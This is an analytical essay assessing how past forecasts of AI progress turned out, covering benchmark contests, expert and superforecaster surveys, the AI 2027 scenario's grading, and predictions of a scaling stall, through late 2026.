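A paper from Anthropic's research institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The extreme figure is more than four times the economists' forecast under rapid progress, but Jones and colleagues assume that AI is actually doing the work, while Karger and colleagues assume only that it could.

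The results of LEAP's tenth survey were closer to the AI experts' view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in that scenario would be at least 10%.

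### How much agreement between groups is worth

The groups differ less than one would expect from public arguments about AI. Members of the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of LEAP's early forecasts, while superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts or were slightly more cautious. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave statistically different answers in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8%, when chance alone would produce 5%. This gives little support to the popular idea that economists are sceptics and company staff are enthusiasts, although a difference could easily go undetected with only 20 panel members from five leading companies.

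This agreement is limited evidence because the groups did not reach their views separately. They read the same news, see the same benchmark results and receive the same background information. When LEAP asked about AI use at work, it told respondents that people were using AI in about 2% of work hours. That figure came from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4%. Everyone who relied on the 2% figure started too low, and adding more respondents would not have corrected the error.

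A formula shows how much such shared errors matter. If each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ<sup>2</sup>(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging 339 forecasts reduces the variance to 1/339 of one person's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging only halves the variance, as it would with two independent forecasters. Even if ρ is 0.1, the whole panel reduces the variance only about as much as ten independent forecasters would. Nobody has measured ρ for LEAP, but the groups' medians for late 2026 were within half an hour of each other, and all the groups missed the same jump in programming and mathematics.

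The superforecasters' record deserves some weight because it comes from scored questions. However, most of those questions were about geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is often right. That habit may have misled them about AI in 2025. They have since revised their views more than the experts have, and by spring 2026 they expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than they had before.

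Company leaders are the clear exception to the consensus. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Todd finds that leaders were only slightly too optimistic in the past, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His scoring is informal, and he chose which statements to count. Elon Musk was wrong by a larger margin. He suggested in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but even in November 2026 no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Leaders also have an interest in impressing investors. But they see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their short-range forecasts draw on information that the panel lacks.

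The disagreement within the panel may be more useful than its medians. The median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions and look at their forecasts on other questions. If the same people also did well on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize question, their forecasts for 2030 would deserve more weight than the panel's average.

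## How forecasts of test scores and mathematical results turned out

We can't score most of LEAP's forecasts until 2030, but several older forecasting contests have ended. Participants made numerical predictions of how well AI would do by a certain date, and organisers later compared them with the results. We can therefore measure the errors and check whether simple extrapolation would have done better.

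### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

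| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had created. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year. It rose sevenfold when Google announced its Minerva model on the last day of the forecast period. If Google had waited one more day, the 2022 forecast would have been much closer. But the forecasters had also predicted a score of a little over 50% for 2025, and Minerva almost reached that level three years early.

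Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, did no better. Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 for a separate prediction of the 2026 score, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. Hypermind limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thinks it very unlikely that a wider range would have prevented his miss on MATH.

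Simple extrapolation would have failed to predict MATH scores in both of the first two years. In 2021 the test was new and had only a few low scores, so there was no trend to extend. In 2022 the trend consisted of a single large increase. An S-curve through the 2021 and 2022 scores would have reached about 95% by mid-2023, while the actual score was 69.6%.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of his range. For MATH, he had listed likely improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, and their effects were plausibly about as large as he expected. He mainly overlooked that developers would also train larger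 models on more data.

Forecasters on Metaculus, another platform, did about as well as Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for 2023 was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

Extrapolating from training compute might have worked for MMLU. A reader's comment on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists three models with their compute and their share of wrong answers. Between the first two, each tenfold increase in compute cut wrong answers by about 31%. Extending that rate to GPT-4's compute gives a score of 84%, two points below the actual score. However, this calculation uses an estimate of GPT-4's compute that forecasters didn't have in 2022, and the weakest of the three models was barely better than guessing.

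The best MATH score was 94.8% by January 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021). The 2021 forecast for mid-2025 was therefore more than 40 points too low. The final Metaculus forecast was 95%, but people could revise it until the day the question closed, so its accuracy is weak evidence of their foresight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

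The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants tried to persuade one another and could then revise their forecasts. The institute's review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

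Four of the answers concerned AI's test results. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
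| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on every question, but the experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had come close to that in the month when most of them answered. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time for their forecasts.

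The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole tournament, despite the experts' advantage on some questions. Across the 38 questions, the typical member of each group was no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change or one of extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

Those averages are a poor guide to AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. For example, the median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Predicting no change would have worked well there, but it would have failed on all four AI questions.

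The forecasters' misses on AI seem specific to AI, or at least to language models, rather than part of a general tendency to underestimate technology. In their climate forecasts, they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 instead of the $3.50 to $4.50 they expected. Extrapolating the trend would have worked better than assuming no change for a test such as MMLU, but it could not have predicted the date of the first Olympiad gold.

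### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

In December 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened a survey to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median forecasts for test scores were mostly close to the actual scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

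| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
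| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the average miss was about 10 points. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Those ranges contained it 81% of the time on average for the five tests, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because its errors cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had also guessed too high. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by December and thought even 75% was reasonable, partly based on simulations of the trend. The 24% figure also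 came from OpenAI's own test, and o3 scored only 18.7% when Epoch AI tested it.

Forecasts for Cybench would have been more accurate if respondents had relied more on extending recent scores. Some instead pointed to the test's difficulty, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish a high score in hacking. On SWE-bench, by contrast, respondents expected scores to rise quickly to the top of the S-curve, but progress slowed earlier.

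Extending the revenue trend would have given too low a forecast. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's August revenue. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the median forecast's growth factor of 3.4 gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

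Respondents also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy level would, and both levels rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it rose as well. Many had focused on whether AI could invent a new kind of threat, but a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

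Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later showed no statistically significant difference in how accurately they forecast test scores. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much such scores mean, so the accuracy of these forecasts doesn't settle which long-range view is right.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed in January. It covers test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The organisers can't score it until the year ends, but some of its forecasts can already be checked.

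Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of transformative AI relied on computing power, came third in the 2025 survey. She had overestimated nearly every test score and underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the best ECI score at the end of 2026 was 169, which simply extrapolates from the December 2025 record of 154 at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by November, so her forecast was too low by about four months of progress.

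Cotra's median forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was 24 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised the figure in case progress had sped up. By early March, her forecast already looked too low.

The choice of trend mattered most in forecasting task length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach about 13 hours by September 2026. If it doubled every 109 days, the rate METR had measured for models released since 2024, it would reach about 33 hours. GPT-6 Astra's task length was about 40 hours, or a working week, though on a revised set of tasks. Over this period of less than a year, the trend based on the shorter, more recent record was more accurate.

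Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts in August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of them. She had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems achieved perfect scores in July.

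She had given only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the papers. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, there was little doubt that AI could do the mathematics, but it was still unclear whether it could write up the results.

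AI was progressing much more slowly at everyday organisation. In August, Cotra knew of no case of AI organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, one of the tasks she had thought likely. An AI-planned wedding still looked far off. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

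### Epoch AI's predictions for 2030

Epoch AI's September 2025 projection of compute and investment also covered what AI would be able to do by 2030. For each field, Epoch AI chose relevant benchmarks and fitted an S-curve to the record-setting scores over time. It called the results a fairly conservative baseline because they left out abilities that no benchmark yet measured.

| Field | Prediction | Outcome so far |
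|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | SWE-bench Verified solved in 2026 | 80.9% by the end of 2025 |
| Research programming | RE-Bench solved in 2027 | 1.13 by the end of 2025, with 1.5 counted as solved |
| Hard mathematics | FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | 94% by September 2026 |
| New theorems | AI plausibly proves substantial results alone before 2030 | AI settled several open questions in 2026 |
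| Molecular biology | PoseBusters (how molecules bind to proteins) solved in a few years, ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) by 2030 | Too early to score |

The mathematics predictions were too cautious. AI nearly solved FrontierMath before the earliest year Epoch AI had named. Epoch AI also expected AI to assist mathematicians by 2030 the way coding tools assisted programmers in 2025. Its *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI by August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

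Epoch AI had named proving a substantial new theorem without human help as a task on which AI had not yet improved much with more computing power. There was no benchmark to extrapolate from, so "plausible before 2030" was a judgement, and the first results came within a year.

In software, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 AI would independently fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems. METR's week-long tasks suggest that AI could do much of this by late 2026 on self-contained jobs. But OpenAI's agents still failed at most coding tasks inside the company's systems. Epoch AI had warned that the need for human supervision might hold back more open-ended work.

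The biology predictions will take longer to check, and the practical ones will take longest. Trials and approval for a new drug usually take about eight years, so Epoch AI expected the drugs approved in 2030 to be ones already in development in 2025, however quickly AI improved. Rapid gains in AI test scores since 2025 therefore give little reason to change this forecast.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

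In the summer of 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier of 48 research-level problems to FrontierMath. Scores on that tier went from close to zero to almost 100% in 14 months.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

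The early scores were very noisy because each problem was worth about two points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. A forecaster in late 2025 would have been fitting a curve to scores that differed by only a few problems.

By early 2026, forecasting was more practical. If GPT-5.4 Pro's score came eight months after the launch, a straight line through the first and third scores in the table gives 62% for September. An S-curve gives 79%, which is much closer but still about 19 points too low.

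Faulty questions may explain much of the remaining error. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed another seven, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the remaining 41. A right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores were probably too low.

GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original 48 problems. If the 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed were all impossible to get right, it solved 18 of the other 29, or 62%. Adjusting the launch score in the same way raises the S-curve's forecast for September from 79% to about 94%. Some of the corrections probably made no difference to scores, so the best estimate lies between those two forecasts. Much of the apparent sudden leap in the summer of 2026 could therefore have been an ordinary S-curve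 that errors in the test had hidden.

Results from early 2026 show no sign that OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems inflated its scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, though the difference was not statistically significant.

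AI is back near zero on a new, harder mathematics test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Anyone forecasting the 2027 score has a new test, a very low score and no trend to work from, much as Steinhardt's forecasters did in 2021.

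### How the choice of questions affects the record

Forecasters have underestimated AI most on mathematics, hacking, revenue and help with biological weapons. Their forecasts have been most accurate over a single year, on tests where models already had middling scores. They overestimated public concern and resistance to misleading images. But this pattern depends partly on which questions people chose to ask.

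One source of bias is that a record score can't fall, so a forecast for a new and difficult test can be far too low but only slightly too high. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record was already 6.9%, so they could have been at most six points too high but as many as 87 too low. Organisers tend to choose tests that AI hasn't yet mastered, so they should expect the large misses to be underestimates even if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction.

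Organisers also prefer questions with clear answers, so contests mostly cover the kind of work on which AI tends to improve fastest. In Steinhardt's contest, AI fell short of the forecast only on the one test that measured robustness. An earlier analysis of a broader range of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

Yes-or-no questions with short deadlines can make forecasters look too optimistic instead. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, makes predictions for the following 12 months and then grades them. It finds that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded this as wrong a year later, but the prediction subsequently came true. If the forecast had been of a test score, it could have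 been given partial credit for being close.

Counting each miss separately also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament both included questions on MATH and MMLU, and the advances in language models that raised scores on those benchmarks also raised them on QuALITY and at the Olympiad. Anyone who didn't foresee those advances would have been wrong on all of these questions. The underestimates from 2021 and 2022 are therefore closer to one or two large surprises than to half a dozen separate ones.

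## How forecasts of rapid take-off and of a stall turned out

Entrants in forecasting contests predict single numbers, such as next year's best score on a test. Other forecasters have described the whole course of AI, and some of them rejected steady progress. They predicted either a rapid take-off, in which AI takes over its own development and makes years of progress within months, or a stall, in which the methods behind recent gains stop working. Enough time has passed to check the early parts of both kinds of forecast.

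### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published the year-by-year forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that companies would build ever larger models until about 2023, find it hard to go bigger, and then work on letting models run for longer before they answered. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He also expected AI to reach human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

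Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were close to what happened. Reasoning models run for longer before they answer, as he predicted, and his compute figure was about right for 2024, although Grok 4 used ten times as much a year later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the essay reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. Two of the dated events came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. AI matched people at Diplomacy in late 2022, and the United States restricted chip exports to China that same year, not in 2024.

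Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into camps. In a discussion on the AI blog Second Thoughts, a critic notes that one of the scenario writers has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than feared.

### AI 2027 and its grading

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the project's best-known forecast, is a scenario that follows a fictional company from mid-2025. At first the company's AI agents are unreliable personal assistants. By early 2026 they speed up its work on algorithms by 50%, and by the end of that year AI is disrupting the job market for junior programmers. Early in 2027 the agents triple the pace of the company's work on algorithms. Within months AI overtakes people at every task, and superintelligence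 arrives by the end of the year.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over many later years, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come after it. Alexander called the scenario an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

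The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Worth $500 billion in October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
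| Personal-assistant agents struggle to win many users | Correct |

For each quantity, the group compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. Averaged over categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

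The critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what it had predicted. The objection is strong because a scenario can be right about data centres but wrong about take-off. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that the companies' revenue, which reflects real use, has since passed the scenario's figure.

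The task-length prediction is hard to grade because it has more than one version. The chart that the group published with the scenario contained an error. In 2025, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew at 66% of the pace shown in that chart, but at 104% of the pace in the model that the chart was supposed to show. For the end of 2026, that original model gives about three working weeks, and the group's newer model, adjusted to the speed of the scenario, gives about a working year. The actual figure in the autumn was roughly eight hours, based on the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The original model's forecast was therefore about 15 times too high, and the newer model's was about 260 times too high. Naam, who used records of real work instead of benchmarks, found a gap of more than a hundredfold.

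A factor of 15 is just under four doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach three working weeks in about November 2027, so the more favourable version of the forecast was nearly a year too early.

By August 2026 the group had raised its overall grade, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They counted two clear misses: China had not merged its AI companies' research into one national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not moved. The forecast that Chinese models would trail by about six months was nearly right, as the measured gap was about seven.

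### How the authors' own dates moved

The group's forecasts for the main event moved by years in both directions. One milestone it tracks is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using for programming. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for a slightly more demanding version. By the end of 2025, his median for the automated coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delay to a "doom timeline", with superintelligence now expected in 2034.

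Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo a median of mid-2028 and Lifland one of mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires 11 doublings, so this change brings the date forward by 16 months.

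In August the group tried another method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies work twice as fast, that the gain (the factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This date depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody can measure well. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the same calculation gives the autumn of 2027. Starting from a factor of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it gives the spring of 2030.

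The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's doubling, and from the 80% of it credited to AI, that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, because a company would have to prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI.

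At the end of 2026, the scenario was ahead of schedule on research speed and revenue, behind on task length, and wrong about China. The rest of the scenario depends on research speed, but the lead there is the least certain of these results. It rests on one company and on a report with most of its evidence removed, and the same group had put research speed far behind schedule nine months earlier.

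### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. That did not happen across the software industry by September 2025. Amodei later said that it was true inside Anthropic, the company best placed to fulfil the prediction, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026) reports that the figure for code accepted into the company's systems was still only "more than 80 percent" in June 2026, nine months after the deadline.

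The direction was right, and expecting coding tools to stay at their early 2025 level would have been a larger mistake. But a high share of code doesn't mean AI does the same share of the job. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. People still directed and reviewed the work.

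Anthropic made a bolder forecast in the same month of 2025, expecting AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* With a few weeks of the period left, AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics. It has not reached it in most other fields, as the models' results on Epoch AI's own work suggest.

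### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

The best-known forecasts of a stall date from November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns.

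The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a muted reception. Sutskever's narrow claim about pre-training also held for about a year, at least at OpenAI, where pre-training scores stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2.

The broader conclusion, that AI itself was levelling off, proved wrong almost at once. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports appeared. The best ECI score rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 174 in November 2026, an increase twice the gap between GPT-4 and o1. Pre-training also began to improve again in 2026. People who predicted a stall were right that one method was producing smaller gains, but they underestimated the chance that developers would find another.

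### GPT-5 and the autumn of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When it did not come, commentators again asked whether AI had stopped improving.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by GPT-5's release. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. But he calculated that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress on this measure had sped up, so GPT-5 disappointed only people who had expected a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5.

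The pessimism lasted through the autumn. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and former OpenAI researcher, dismissed much of AI's output as "slop" and thought general AI was another decade away. By December, after trying new coding agents, he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. Twyman also reports that Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, became more pessimistic about the pace of AI early in 2026 and publicly reversed his view about two months later. Wiblin credited the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out in November 2025. Karpathy's ten-year forecast may still prove correct, because an AI can transform programming without matching people at everything else.

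The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more developed argument for slow progress in the near term in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying experts to build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this would be a waste of money if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that general AI was not close if they could not. He thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem of learning. He still expected explosive progress in the long run.

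His point about learning has held up better than the general mood of that autumn. At Anthropic, AI still helps mainly as an assistant. But it has sped up research without learning as people do, a possibility he underrated. The best ECI score has also risen faster since GPT-5 than it did before.

### AI as Normal Technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. Its main claim is about how quickly AI will be adopted, though commentators often treat it as the sceptical counterpart to that scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products. They accept that methods may improve quickly but argue that adoption will take decades, as it did with electricity, because firms have to reorganise their work and because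 mistakes can do serious harm in fields such as medicine. High benchmark scores don't contradict this, so the right test is what has happened to work and the economy.

On those measures the essay has been fairly accurate so far. People used generative AI in only 5.7% of American work hours at the end of 2025, though that was higher than most forecasts. Greenblatt expects far faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but in April 2026 he put AI's contribution to American output at about 0.5% in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He saw no large effect on overall employment, though he thought companies were hiring noticeably fewer junior programmers.

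Some evidence counts against the essay's central claim. Greenblatt calculated that if AI revenue doubled or tripled during 2026, AI might add about one percentage point to American growth that year, though official statistics might miss much of it. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then rose from about $55 billion in April to $100 billion in July. Within software companies, adoption has taken months rather than decades. Programming may be a special case, since programmers can test the output easily and need no new equipment. The essay's claim will be wrong if law, accounting and administration follow at a similar speed, but right if they take ten or twenty years, even if AI in 2030 is extremely capable.

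### Forecasts of research acceleration

Only a few people had made numerical forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research. The clearest are in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. Participants were asked how likely effective compute was to grow by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean tripling the earlier pace. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

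Participants also said how those answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The two groups' disagreement about research speed therefore came mostly from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level. They still disagreed widely about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The survey had so few participants that replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians considerably.

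The question is still open. If every leading developer moved at twice the old pace for two years, they would make four years' worth of progress, but the threshold is six. METR has found a doubling at only one company, though it measured that doubling against a more recent and probably faster period.

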